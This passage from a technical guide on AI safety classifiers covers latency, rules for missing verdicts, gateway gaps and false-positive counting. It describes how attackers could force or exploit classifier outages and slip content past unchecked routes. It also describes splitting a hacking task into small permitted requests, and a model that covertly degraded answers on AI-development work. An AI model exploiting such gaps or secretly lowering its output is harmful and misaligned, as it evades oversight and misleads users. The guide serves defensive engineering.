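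A fast verdict can still come too late if the classifier recognises the harm only several words after it begins. Kavumba and colleagues tested this on 813 unsafe answers in which an earlier team had marked the sentence where the unsafe content began. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. The largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, a comparable classifier, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. The test used a simulated stream and measured the position of the flag in the text. Even an on-time flag may come after the user has read most of an unsafe sentence.

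StreamGuard, like Anthropic's output classifier, is designed to flag text earlier by predicting how an answer will continue. The researchers had four language models complete each unfinished answer four times, scored the 16 results with another safety classifier, and trained StreamGuard to predict the average score. When they used the highest score instead, on-time flags rose to 95.1%, but the false positive rate on harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

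A product can also close the exposure window by holding tokens in small batches and showing each batch only after the classifier approves it. The user waits a little longer for the first words, but the rest of the answer appears at normal speed unless a verdict is late.

### Published measurements

The four classifiers for which these teams published percentiles differ in almost every condition that affects speed.

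| Classifier | Measured by | Hardware and load | Time covered | p50 | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Guardrail (Uber) | Pal and colleagues | One accelerator, 5 to 50 requests/s | Model call, without network | 19–25 ms | 77–104 ms |
| GLiNER Guard | Minko and colleagues | One A100 GPU, 193.6 requests/s | Request to reply, with queueing | 480 ms | 900 ms |
| Reflex-Guard (logistic regression) | Ahmed and colleagues | One T4 GPU, one request at a time | Whole local pipeline | 41 ms | 326 ms |
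| Protect, limited to two output tokens | Avinash and colleagues | One H100 GPU, request rate not given with the results | Each text request | 26 ms | 70 ms |

These latencies can't be used to rank Protect as the fastest classifier and GLiNER Guard as the slowest, because the hardware, loads and tasks differed. The H100 is a much more powerful chip than the T4, and GLiNER Guard was handling nearly 200 requests a second, whereas Reflex-Guard handled one at a time. GLiNER Guard also looks for personal data as well as unsafe content, and Uber's classifier compares each message with a long description of what an agent may do.

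Two teams timed WildGuard, an open safety classifier with 7 billion parameters. Minko and colleagues report 744 ms per request on an A100, while Avinash and colleagues report a median of 21.55 ms on an H100, about 35 times faster. The H100 probably explains only a small part of the difference. Avinash's team also stopped the model after two output tokens and used software built for fast serving.

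The software that runs a model can make a large difference to latency on its own. When Minko's team changed the program running GLiNER Guard, the model's p99 on the same GPU fell from 1,700 ms to 900 ms, and the model handled more requests. Uber's figures have a similar gap. Pal and colleagues list a median of 95 ms for their chosen model in a comparison of candidates, but 19 to 25 ms in a later load test. They say a new serving design made calls about 30% faster, which is too little to explain the difference.

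The load test shows how the design of a classifier's task can make it faster. Uber's classifier outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", so it spends nearly all its time reading the prompt. About 93% of what it reads is the same on every request, so the system stores the results of processing that part and reuses them. The limit on prompt length caps the remaining work.

The choice of statistic also affects which classifier looks best. Avinash and colleagues tested Protect, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 on 1,024 texts and emphasise that Protect had the lowest maximum latency, at 89 ms against 110 ms for WildGuard and 138 ms for Llama Guard 4. But Protect also had the highest p99, at 70 ms against 51 and 61 ms. The p99 is the better guide because it depends on about ten requests, while the maximum depends on only one.

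The *Reflex-Guard* abstract is misleading in a different way, because it combines figures from two versions. It gives 95.9% detection of harmful prompts at an "end-to-end latency" of 37.6 ms. The version that detected 95.9% averaged 70 ms. The 37.6 ms is the sum of the separately timed parts of the other version. That version averaged 55 ms when Ahmed and colleagues timed the whole pipeline.

Every team in the table measured its own system, and nobody has independently checked the results. They are useful for finding out what slows a classifier down, but a team choosing one should test the candidates on its own hardware and traffic.

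### Two worked objectives

The invented chat product from earlier receives 10 million requests a month. Its guarded model still takes 600 ms to produce the first token and 20 ms for each later one, and it runs the input check alongside generation. The product shows the answer in batches of ten tokens, each 150 ms after the guarded model finishes it, so that the output classifier has time to check it. The first batch is finished at 780 ms and appears at 930 ms. The team could then set these objectives over 30 days:

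- **Input check:** 99% of verdicts arrive within 300 ms, and 99.9% within 900 ms.
- **Output check:** 99.98% of verdicts arrive within 150 ms.

Both timings include time spent in the queue and on the network. A request counts as late if it has no verdict when the timeout expires. Prompts too long for the classifier are counted as uncovered.

Users won't notice an input verdict that takes 800 ms, since nothing appears before 930 ms. The 300 ms limit lets staff catch a slowing classifier before users are affected. The 900 ms limit protects users and permits 10,000 late verdicts a month.

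The output target is strict because a 500-token answer has 50 batches, and any late verdict pauses the answer. If delays are independent and 99.9% of verdicts arrive in time, 4.9% of answers would pause at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). At 99.98%, about 1% would. None of the measurements in the table goes beyond the p99, so the team would have to test whether it can meet this target. If it can't, it could display each batch later or use larger batches, but either would make the user wait longer for the first words.

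An offline job needs a different kind of objective. Suppose a company has a model summarise 2 million customer calls each night, and a classifier must check the summaries between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when staff start to read them. Nobody is waiting for any single verdict, so a p99 of 900 ms is no problem. What matters is the rate:

2,000,000 summaries ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 69 per second

One machine running GLiNER Guard at its measured rate of 193.6 requests a second would finish the job in just under three hours, leaving time to rerun it after a failure. But GLiNER Guard was trained on inputs of at most 384 tokens. If the company had to split each summary into four pieces, one machine would take about 11.5 hours and miss the deadline, so the company would need at least two machines.

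A reasonable objective is for the job to finish by 6 a.m. on at least 29 of every 30 nights. The job should also withhold each summary until the classifier has judged it, because checking 99% of summaries would still leave 20,000 unchecked each night.

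## What to do when the classifier does not answer

The targets for the invented chat product allow 10,000 requests a month to reach the 900 ms timeout without an input verdict. The product has to either answer or reject each of those requests, and every request when the classifier breaks down. If a request takes a route that skips the classifier, the product answers it without registering that a verdict is missing. A team therefore needs a rule for missing verdicts and a reliable way to count them.

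### How a verdict goes missing

| Failure | What the product receives | Does trying again help? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused connection | An immediate rejection | Rarely within the same request |
| Timeout | Nothing before the limit | Often if one machine is slow, not if all are overloaded |
| Error | A code such as 500 or 503 | Sometimes, after a pause |
| Malformed verdict | A reply that the software can't interpret | Seldom, since the usual cause is a bug |
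| One category missing | A verdict on some harms but not others | Depends on why the category failed |
| Request never sent to the classifier | The guarded model's answer, as usual | No |

The first four are fairly easy to detect because the product requested a verdict and did not get a usable one. Even so, the reply can look successful. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter on Azure OpenAI is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered with status code 200. The only sign is an error object among the filter results, so code that checks only the status code would miss the failure. Microsoft advises customers to check for the error object.

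The loss of one category is harder to notice. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, its AI Gateway uses Llama Guard 3 for 13 categories of harm and a separate, smaller model for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to take control of a model). If only the smaller model failed, the customer would still get 13 verdicts on every request. Cloudflare also splits long prompts into chunks and checks each one separately. A team that does the same should treat a missing result for one chunk as a missing verdict on the whole prompt, since that chunk may contain the forbidden content.

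Requests that never reach the classifier cause no errors. For example, *Guardrail Behavior*, a manual page for the company API7's AISIX gateway, says that AISIX does not check files that users upload or download through its Files routes, whatever the customer's settings. ("Guardrail" is the vendors' usual word for a classifier or similar check.) The manual adds that "Telemetry does not report the gap". The log entry for an uploaded file has an empty field for the check's result, and nothing marks the check as missing. Text that AISIX would block in a chat message passes if the user puts it in a file. API7 tells customers to screen files before they reach the gateway.

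An ordinary configuration change can also cause AISIX to skip a check. Suppose a team attaches a check to one model, then adds that model to a group so the gateway can spread requests among several models. Requests addressed to the group skip the check, even when the gateway sends them to that model.

Other gateways have similar gaps. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* warns that the company's gateway does not apply output checks to streamed answers. Since most chat products stream their answers, a customer could switch on an output check and never have it run. In Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, the plugin for the Lakera classifier releases a reply unchecked if it contains only tool calls (a model's instructions to run other software), even though these may be the most dangerous part of an agent's output.

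### Coverage as the common indicator

Coverage catches all six failures if the team defines it strictly enough:

requests with a complete, valid verdict before release ÷ all requests within the classifier's remit

"Complete" means that the verdict includes every category the policy requires. As before, the denominator is the guarded model's own count of requests. Here is an invented month for the chat product:

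| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Complete verdict before release | 9,870,000 |
| Timeout | 10,000 |
| Refused connection or error code | 4,000 |
| Malformed verdict | 1,000 |
| One category missing | 15,000 |
| Never sent to the classifier | 100,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 |

Coverage is 98.7%. A dashboard that left out the 100,000 requests on skipped routes would show 99.7%, and the team would spend its time on timeouts, which are a tenth as common as skipped requests.

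The team can find the missing requests by comparing the two logs for request IDs that have no matching verdict. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* explains that every call to the classifier in the company's gateway carries the ID of the original request. Comparing the logs works only for traffic that passes through the gateway, so a product feature that calls the model directly would appear in neither log.

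Coverage falls whether the product blocks an unchecked request or releases it. The team should count the two outcomes separately, because blocking inconveniences users and releasing may cause harm. It should also record outages separately from real flags. When AISIX blocks a request because a check did not complete, its metrics record the result as "blocked", just as they do for a forbidden request, and only a second label gives the cause. A team that watched only the first label could mistake an outage for a wave of attacks.

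### The choices

Failing closed protects against harm but turns a classifier outage into a product outage, while failing open keeps the product running without that protection. There are three other options, all of which need preparation.

The product can hold the request and try again. If 1% of checks time out at random, a second attempt reduces the share without a verdict to 0.01%. But if they time out because the classifier is overloaded, the second attempts add to the load. AWS's *Timeouts, retries and backoff with jitter* warns that when a timeout is too short, a small rise in latency can cause a complete outage because every request starts being retried. As a precaution, AWS's *REL05-BP05 Set client timeouts* recommends combining retries with a circuit breaker, software that stops calling a failing service for a while and applies the failure rule immediately.

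Retries also take time. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models and can call a classifier on the way. As LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* explains, each new attempt gets the full timeout again, so the longest wait is:

timeout × (number of retries + 1)

With a 5-second timeout, one retry means a wait of up to 10 seconds, and the maximum of five retries means up to 30. A chat user would probably give up before then. The overnight job that summarises customer calls can hold its summaries for hours, so holding is the best choice there.

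A simpler backup check can take over while the main classifier is down. AISIX's keyword filter, for example, runs inside the gateway and calls no outside service, so it keeps working when the network fails. It will miss many jailbreaks, though, because they rarely use obvious words. The backup also has to run on different infrastructure from the main classifier. IsDown, which collects status notices from cloud companies, reports in *Workers AI* (2026) that errors in Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running models, also affected Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and several other products for about an hour on 10 February 2026. A main classifier and a backup that both ran on Workers AI could have failed together.

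Finally, the product can fall back to a less capable model, as Anthropic's products do after some flags. This makes sense only if the weaker model's unchecked answers would be acceptable.

### A rule for choosing

Let q be the chance that a waiting request is harmful, H the harm done if it passes, and B the cost of blocking a benign one. Letting the request through costs qH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)B. The product should therefore fail closed when:

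qH > (1 − q)B

H is the average harm of letting a harmful request through, so any estimate of it should allow for the fact that the guarded model may refuse on its own. Anthropic's jailbreak test suggests that those refusals give little protection against determined attackers.

In the next table, a cost of 1 is the cost of blocking one casual chat request. All the numbers are invented.

| Category and product | q | H | B | qH | (1 − q)B | Rule |
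|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic requests to a shopping assistant | 10% | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Open |
| Hate speech in a school tutoring app | 0.5% | 400 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Closed |
| Unsafe drug doses in an app for nurses | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | 1.00 | 49.95 | Open |
| Chemical weapons in a general chatbot | 0.001% | 10,000,000 | 1 | 100.00 | 1.00 | Closed |

Harmful requests are far more common at the shopping assistant than at the chatbot, but they do little damage, so the shopping assistant can fail open. The nurses' app also fails open, because a nurse who can't get an answer may have a patient waiting. The tutoring app is a close call, since the two sides would be about equal if q were half as large. Nobody can measure H for chemical weapons with any confidence, but the rule would still be to fail closed even if the estimate were nearly 100 times too high.

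Many classifiers judge all their categories at once, so an outage leaves every category unchecked. The failure rule for the strictest category then applies to the whole request. Cloudflare's gateway, for example, blocks an unchecked request if the customer has set at least one category to "block". A general chatbot with a weapons policy would have to block everything during a full outage, unless it had a separate backup for weapons.

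The same costs show when a backup is worth having. If it catches a share d of harmful requests and wrongly blocks a share f of benign ones, its average cost per request is:

q(1 − d)H + (1 − q)fB

Suppose q is 0.1%, B is 1, and the backup catches 60% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of benign ones.

| H | Fail open | Fail closed | Backup check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
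| 10,000 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 4.05 |

The backup is the best option when H is between about 83 and 2,370. For more serious harms, the backup lets too much through, so the product should fail closed.

### When hostile users know about the outage

A value of q estimated from ordinary traffic may be much too low during an outage. The invented service from the first section receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them forbidden, so in a one-hour outage it would receive about 4,167 requests, about four of them forbidden. If hostile users notice that the classifier is down and send another 400 forbidden requests, q rises from 0.1% to 8.8%. For a category with H at 100 and B at 1, the expected loss per request from failing open then rises from 0.1 to 8.8, while the loss from failing closed falls slightly, from 1.0 to 0.9, so failing closed becomes the better choice.

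Hostile users may learn of an outage from a public status page, or by sending a mildly forbidden request every few minutes until one gets through. They can also cause an outage by flooding the classifier with requests, and a very long prompt may make a single check time out. If the product fails open, anyone who sends such a prompt can bypass the classifier at any time.

A request that the gateway cannot read is riskier than a classifier outage, because the sender controls the request's format. On the input side, AISIX has one setting for both. A customer who sets it to fail open so that an outage won't stop the product also lets through requests that the scanner can't parse. It would be safer to always block unreadable requests and fail open only when the classifier is unreachable.

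Failing closed also helps attackers, since anyone who can overload the classifier can then shut down the product. Per-account rate limits reduce both risks.

### Timeouts and several components in a row

The timeout determines how many requests fall under the failure rule on a normal day. If the team sets it at the classifier's p99 latency, 1% of requests will time out. Suppose the product receives 10 million requests a month and the classifier's false positive rate is 0.05%. The classifier would wrongly flag about 5,000 requests, and 100,000 would time out. If the product fails closed, timeouts would block about 20 times as many legitimate requests as false positives would, so users would hardly notice an improvement in the classifier's accuracy.

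Amazon's engineers first choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and then set the timeout at the matching latency percentile, here the p99.9. For the chat product, this would mean 10,000 timeouts a month, still twice the number of false positives. Setting the timeout at the p99.95 would make the two numbers equal.

During an outage, a longer timeout makes every user wait longer before the failure rule applies. Separate time limits for connecting and responding help, because the product can give up quickly if it can't connect and wait longer once the classifier has accepted the request.

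Common advice on this point is sometimes inconsistent. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide published by the monitoring company Splunk, recommends that safety-critical checks fail closed when they time out, but it also recommends failing open, "with aggressive alerting", when a check takes more than 200 ms. A check that is too slow has timed out, so the two rules conflict whenever a safety-critical check is too slow. Reflex-Guard, with a p99 latency of 326 ms, would leave more than 1% of requests unchecked under the second rule.

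Outages come on top of timeouts. A TrueFoundry customer who switches on its built-in content moderation and prompt-injection checks depends on OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Prompt Shield as well as on the guarded model. Extending the earlier calculation to three independent components at 99.9% gives:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

The remaining 0.3% of a 30-day month is about 130 minutes. If the system fails closed, users get no answers during that time, even though each supplier has met a 99.9% target. If it fails open, that falls to 43 minutes, but for about 86 minutes answers go out with at least one check missing. Shared infrastructure would make the outages overlap, reducing total downtime but making it more likely that both checks are missing at once.

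### What gateways do by default

The vendors' manuals describe quite different behaviour.

| Product | When no verdict arrives | Other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Blocks if any category is set to "block" | Continues unchecked if categories are set only to "flag" |
| LiteLLM, general interface | Blocks | Continues if the classifier is unreachable, or on any error |
| TrueFoundry | Blocks in "Enforce" mode | Continues in "Enforce But Ignore On Error" and "Audit" modes |
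| AISIX | Blocks, since version 0.11.0 | Continues and records the reason |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Continues, with an error note | The customer's code can discard the answer |

Under Cloudflare's rule, the choice between flagging and blocking also determines what happens during an outage. A customer might choose "flag" because the classifier has too many false positives to be trusted with blocking, and then get no evaluation at all when it fails. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* mentioned only the blocking half of the rule. Azure's behaviour is also surprising, because a fault can switch off the default filter without the approval that most customers need to do so.

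LiteLLM's `unreachable_fallback` setting covers network failures, timeouts and HTTP codes 502, 503 and 504, which usually mean that a server in between could not get an answer. A customer can set it to fail open and still have LiteLLM block requests when the classifier returns a malformed verdict. Turning off the broader `fail_on_error` setting lets requests through on any failure. LiteLLM warns against doing this for a check used as a hard security boundary, and logs every such bypass at its most serious level.

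These defaults apply only to LiteLLM's general interface. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* says the Gray Swan classifier fails open after 30 seconds by default, so during an outage a user could wait half a minute for an unchecked answer. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* says the Palo Alto Networks classifier blocks after 10 seconds by default. A team that switched from one to the other without reading the settings would reverse its failure rule.

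Fiddler, another classifier vendor, has two defaults for a single check. LiteLLM blocks the request if it can't reach Fiddler's service. If the service answers but its own model has timed out, the request goes through unless the customer has changed a second setting. Someone who read only the first setting would believe that the system fails closed in both cases.

TrueFoundry suggests starting in "Audit" mode, moving to "Enforce But Ignore On Error", and using "Enforce" where a customer needs strict compliance. This is a sensible way to introduce a check for minor harms. For a weapons classifier, the middle stage would let requests through unchecked during an outage, and anyone who noticed the outage could exploit it.

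Defaults also change. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX let requests through when a classifier was unreachable, unless the customer had chosen otherwise. For customers of the open-source version who had never changed the setting, upgrading switched AISIX from failing open to failing closed.

### The Cloudflare incident of 27 October 2026

Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps includes a check for unsafe topics. At 16:31 UTC on 27 October 2026, the company said it was investigating "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection". Three minutes later, according to Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), it had identified the problem and was working on a fix. IsDown later listed the incident as resolved, apparently on the same day.

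Neither notice gives the cause, the duration, the number of customers affected or, most important for customers, whether the affected requests were blocked or went through unchecked. The fault affected only one kind of detection, and only some of the time, so a customer who relied on a simple test of whether the service was running could easily have missed it.

In an earlier and more direct loss of coverage, Cloudflare failed to scan some AI Gateway prompts for confidential data, a fault it investigated on 26 May 2026. IsDown's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026) gives the duration as 22 minutes in one place and 6 minutes in another. Public notices contain so little detail that customers have to rely on their own records to find out which prompts went unscanned.

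### A procedure for missing verdicts

The following procedure is for the invented chat product. The time limits are starting points, and another product would need its own.

1. **Before an outage.** The classifier's owner writes down, for each category, whether the product fails closed, fails open or uses a backup. The product's owner agrees to the list in advance.
2. **Detection.** Software compares the guarded model's request count with the number of complete verdicts every minute, by route and by category. It alerts staff if coverage stays below 99.5% for five minutes, or if any route or category has traffic but no verdicts for one minute. It also sends a harmless test request with a known verdict along every route each minute.
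3. **First response.** The product waits 900 ms for the input check and then applies the written rule automatically. If the output check stops partway through an answer, the product shows nothing beyond the last approved batch. Unreadable requests are always blocked.
4. **Who decides.** The person on duty for the classifier may make the rule stricter alone. Making it looser requires the classifier's owner and a second manager, who record their reasons. Nobody may open the weapons category.
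5. **Time limits.** Permission to fail open in a category that normally fails closed expires after 15 minutes unless both people renew it. If the product is still blocking requests after 30 minutes, the owner decides whether to switch to a backup check or a less capable model that the team has already tested.
6. **User notice.** Users see a message that the service is temporarily unable to process the request and that they can try again later. The message must not accuse them of breaking a rule, and the block must not count against their account. It should not reveal which check is down.
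7. **Later review.** The product keeps unchecked requests and answers, as far as its privacy rules allow, and runs them through the classifier once it recovers. Staff read whatever it flags and investigate accounts that sent many forbidden requests.
8. **Drills.** Every three months, and after each gateway upgrade, the team causes all six failures on purpose in a test system. It refuses connections, delays verdicts, returns errors and malformed replies, disables one category, and sends requests along a route that skips the classifier. A drill passes only if the product takes the right action and coverage falls.

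The review in step 7 takes little computing or staff time. At 10 million requests a month, a 43-minute outage affects about 10,000 requests. One machine running GLiNER Guard at its measured rate could classify that many short texts in under a minute. At the 0.28% flag rate from the first section's example, staff would have about 28 cases to read. The review can't undo any harm, but it can show whether hostile users took advantage of the outage.

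The review of affected requests has to start from when the fault began, which may be long before the first alert. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) reports that, while working on a fault in its bot detection in May 2026, the company found that some customers had been affected since before 1 April. A team that had kept only the last week's requests could not have reviewed most of that period.

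## Counting and reporting false positives

Some of a classifier's flags will be wrong, and most of the wrong ones affect people asking ordinary questions. Before a team can count wrong flags, it has to decide what makes a flag wrong.

### Two standards for a wrong flag

A flag is a false positive under a policy standard if the written rules permit the request, and under a harm standard if the request was harmless, whatever the rules say. If a policy forbids some harmless requests on purpose, flags on those requests are false positives only under the harm standard.

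Anthropic has adopted such a policy for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The blocked requests include a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but close to forbidden ones. This margin makes the classifier harder to fool, because a harmful request disguised as ordinary research may still fall inside it.

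The table applies both standards to some invented requests, all of which the classifier flags.

| Flagged request | Wrong by the policy? | Wrong because harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | Yes | Yes |
| A patient's question about a lab result, in June | No | Yes |
| The same question after Anthropic narrowed the rules in August | Yes | Yes |
| An honest drug developer's question about a toxin | No | Yes |
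| A request for help with a biological weapon | No | No |

In a single post, Anthropic first uses "false positives" to mean flags on content outside the classifier's scope (the policy standard), and later applies the term to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin (the harm standard). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the updated model, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes requests inside the margin.

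The weakness of the policy standard is that a company could bring its biology false positives close to zero by forbidding all biology questions, since every flag on one would then be correct. The harm standard avoids this but is harder to apply, because a reviewer who sees only the text of a request often can't tell medical work from an attempt to make a weapon. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

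It is more practical to call a flag a false positive only when the policy permits the request, and to keep a separate count of "margin blocks" for harmless requests that the policy forbids. This separates the classifier's errors from a drawback of the policy. Users experience both in the same way, so a company should publish both counts.

### From a flag rate to a false positive rate

A flag rate is easy to obtain, because the software counts flags automatically, but it changes when the traffic changes. Suppose a product receives 10 million requests in a month, 100 of them harmful by the policy. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.05%:

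correct flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95
false positives = 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

About 5,000 of the 5,095 flags, or 98%, are false positives. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one in 105,000 permitted requests.

The next table keeps the classifier the same and changes only the number of harmful requests.

| Harmful requests in 10 million | Correct flags | False positives | Flag rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
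|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5,000 | 0.05% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 0.14% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 4,950 | 1.00% | 5% |

The flag rate rises about twentyfold from the first row to the last, although the classifier treats permitted requests the same way in every row. A wave of attacks could therefore look like a sudden increase in false positives. A classifier that has stopped recognising attacks will have a lower flag rate, which can look like a drop in false positives.

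To find the false positive rate, people have to read some of the flagged requests. The team draws a random sample of flags, and reviewers label each one by the written policy. If F is the number of flags, w the share of the sample that the policy permits, and N the number of requests that received a verdict, then:

false positive rate ≈ w × F ÷ N

The denominator of the false positive rate should strictly be the number of permitted requests, but harmful requests are so rare that using all requests makes little difference. Suppose reviewers read 400 of the 5,095 flagged requests in the first row of the table and find that the policy permits 392 of them, or 98%. The estimate is then 4,993 false positives, a rate of 0.050%. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in sampling, is 96.1% to 99.0% for the share of wrong flags and 0.049% to 0.050% for the false positive rate, so 400 labels are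 enough for a very precise estimate.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if the reviewers had misread the policy. Two people should therefore label part of the sample independently, and the team should publish how often they disagree.

Companies may also use a language model as the reviewer. To test Fable 5.1 on defensive security work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions. This costs little and reduces the number of private conversations that employees read, but the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the classifier. For a second test, on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had selected, so conversations that the probes missed would be absent from the sample.

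Reviewers also need access to stored traffic to label flags after the fact. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to help identify false positives. If a customer's contract forbids storage, reviewers can't label that customer's flags later, and the published false positive rate will cover only the other customers.

Reviewers cannot find misses by reading flagged traffic, and a random sample of unflagged traffic would rarely contain one. In this example, there are 5 misses in nearly 10 million requests.

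### Requests and sessions

A small false positive rate per request can become a noticeable rate per session, just as rare slow checks add up over a long task. The table uses the same formula, assuming each request has an independent 0.05% chance of a false positive.

| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 22.1% |
| 1,000 | 39.4% |

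For illustration, an AI agent working for hours can easily make hundreds of requests, so its users will run into false positives far more often than people who ask a chatbot one or two questions.

In practice, flags cluster within conversations because the flagged text usually stays in the conversation. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that sending the same conversation back to Fable 5 after a block will trigger the block again. As with slow checks, clustering means that flags affect fewer sessions but occur more often in each affected session.

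A fallback also continues after the flagged request that triggered it. Suppose a session has 100 requests, the classifier flags only the 20th, and a less capable model answers that request and the remaining 80. A company could truthfully report that 1% of requests were flagged, that the less capable model gave 81% of the answers, or that 100% of sessions were affected.

On Anthropic's API, a marker in the response shows where the system switched to a fallback model, but later answers that go straight to that model have no marker. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who count fallbacks themselves do so from the usage record, which lists the model behind every answer.

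### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic said in its June announcement that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, went to the older Opus 4.8. The company said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

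The 5% is a flag rate per session. Sessions with a wrongful fallback are a subset of sessions with any fallback, so if the figure is right, fewer than 5% of sessions contained a false positive or a margin block. Anthropic did not say how long a session was or what share of the flags were correct.

An average over all sessions also doesn't show who was affected. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology, and all of them fall back while no others do. The average is 4%, well under the limit, but a biologist can't use the model for work at all. Anthropic said at launch that it intended something close to this.

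Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the 319-page system card disclosed it in a single paragraph. When the safeguard detected work on frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, it deliberately limited the quality of Fable 5's answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

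Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release, and some accused Anthropic of secret sabotage. By the next day the company had apologised and told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change on 11 June. Since then, these requests have gone openly to an Opus model.

At 10 million requests a month, 0.03% would be 3,000 requests. If the safeguard had stayed hidden, hardly anyone could have reported a false positive among them, because a user who gets a poor answer normally assumes that the model could not produce a better one. Outside testers would have had the same difficulty, so the company would have had to find the errors through its own sampling.

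One security argument for hiding safeguards is that notices help attackers. In Anthropic's automated attack test for Fable 5.1, the attacking program learns when the system has blocked it. It can then return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, for up to 400 calls. A human attacker could use notices in the same way. But a vague notice removes most of this help and still lets honest users know that they should complain or try another tool.

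### The August and September updates

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June and later restored it. On 7 August it announced a new biology classifier, which it had produced in several steps:

1. It rewrote the rules that define forbidden and permitted content, describing benign uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. It generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
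4. It checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve either good or harmful ends.

In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

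The effect on users depended heavily on the product. Anthropic's figures for all fallbacks, on any subject, show cuts of 67%, 55%, 17% and 7% in different products. These figures indicate roughly where the biology flags had been. If the 85% cut applied equally in every product and other fallbacks stayed the same, then:

biology's earlier share of fallbacks = cut in all fallbacks ÷ 0.85

| Cut in all fallbacks | Biology's share before the update | Fallbacks left of every 100 | Of these, biology |
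|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 79% | 33 | 12 |
| 55% | 65% | 45 | 10 |
| 17% | 20% | 83 | 3 |
| 7% | 8% | 93 | 1 |

In two of the products, biology had probably caused most of the fallbacks. In the product with the 7% cut it had caused few, and users there would barely have noticed the update. Products that people use for health questions are probably near the top of the table, and coding tools near the bottom. The assumption that the update cut biology fallbacks equally in every product may be wrong, but the first row doesn't depend on it much. If the number of other fallbacks did not fall, biology must have caused at least 67% of all fallbacks in that product, because removing every biology fallback could not have cut the total by more than biology's share.

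The 85% figure is a reduction in fallbacks, and nobody has published labels for the requests that stopped falling back. Many of them were probably harmless. But Anthropic had meant to block nearly all biology requests at launch, so most of those fallbacks were margin blocks rather than classifier errors, and the improvement came at least partly from new rules.

Some of the 85% may also be harmful requests that the new classifier no longer catches. Anthropic gave no miss rate for either version and said only that the new one would "generally trigger" on the right content. Missed requests can't be identified from fallback counts alone. If a product receives 100 harmful requests a month and detection drops from 95% to 85%, ten more get through, too few to notice among thousands of removed fallbacks.

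Anthropic has published more about misses in cybersecurity. It says Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its own test set of harmful examples, meaning the test is now too easy to reveal differences. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker obtained useful information on two, both dual-use. Finding no failures in 100 harmful questions is still consistent with a miss rate of about 3%.

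As with false positives, the number of misses depends on the standard used to count them. In tests by another firm, Trajectory Labs, attackers broke a hacking task into small requests, each of which the policy allowed. In four sessions they obtained a working exploit, with a weaker model doing the critical steps. No single answer counted as a miss under the policy, but together the answers contributed to an outcome the policy is meant to prevent.

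Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with a further improvement of about 60% in cybersecurity, which Anthropic described in its announcement as a reduction in false positives. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Interventions also include correct flags, so the two statements are equivalent only if correct flags and false positives fell by the same proportion.

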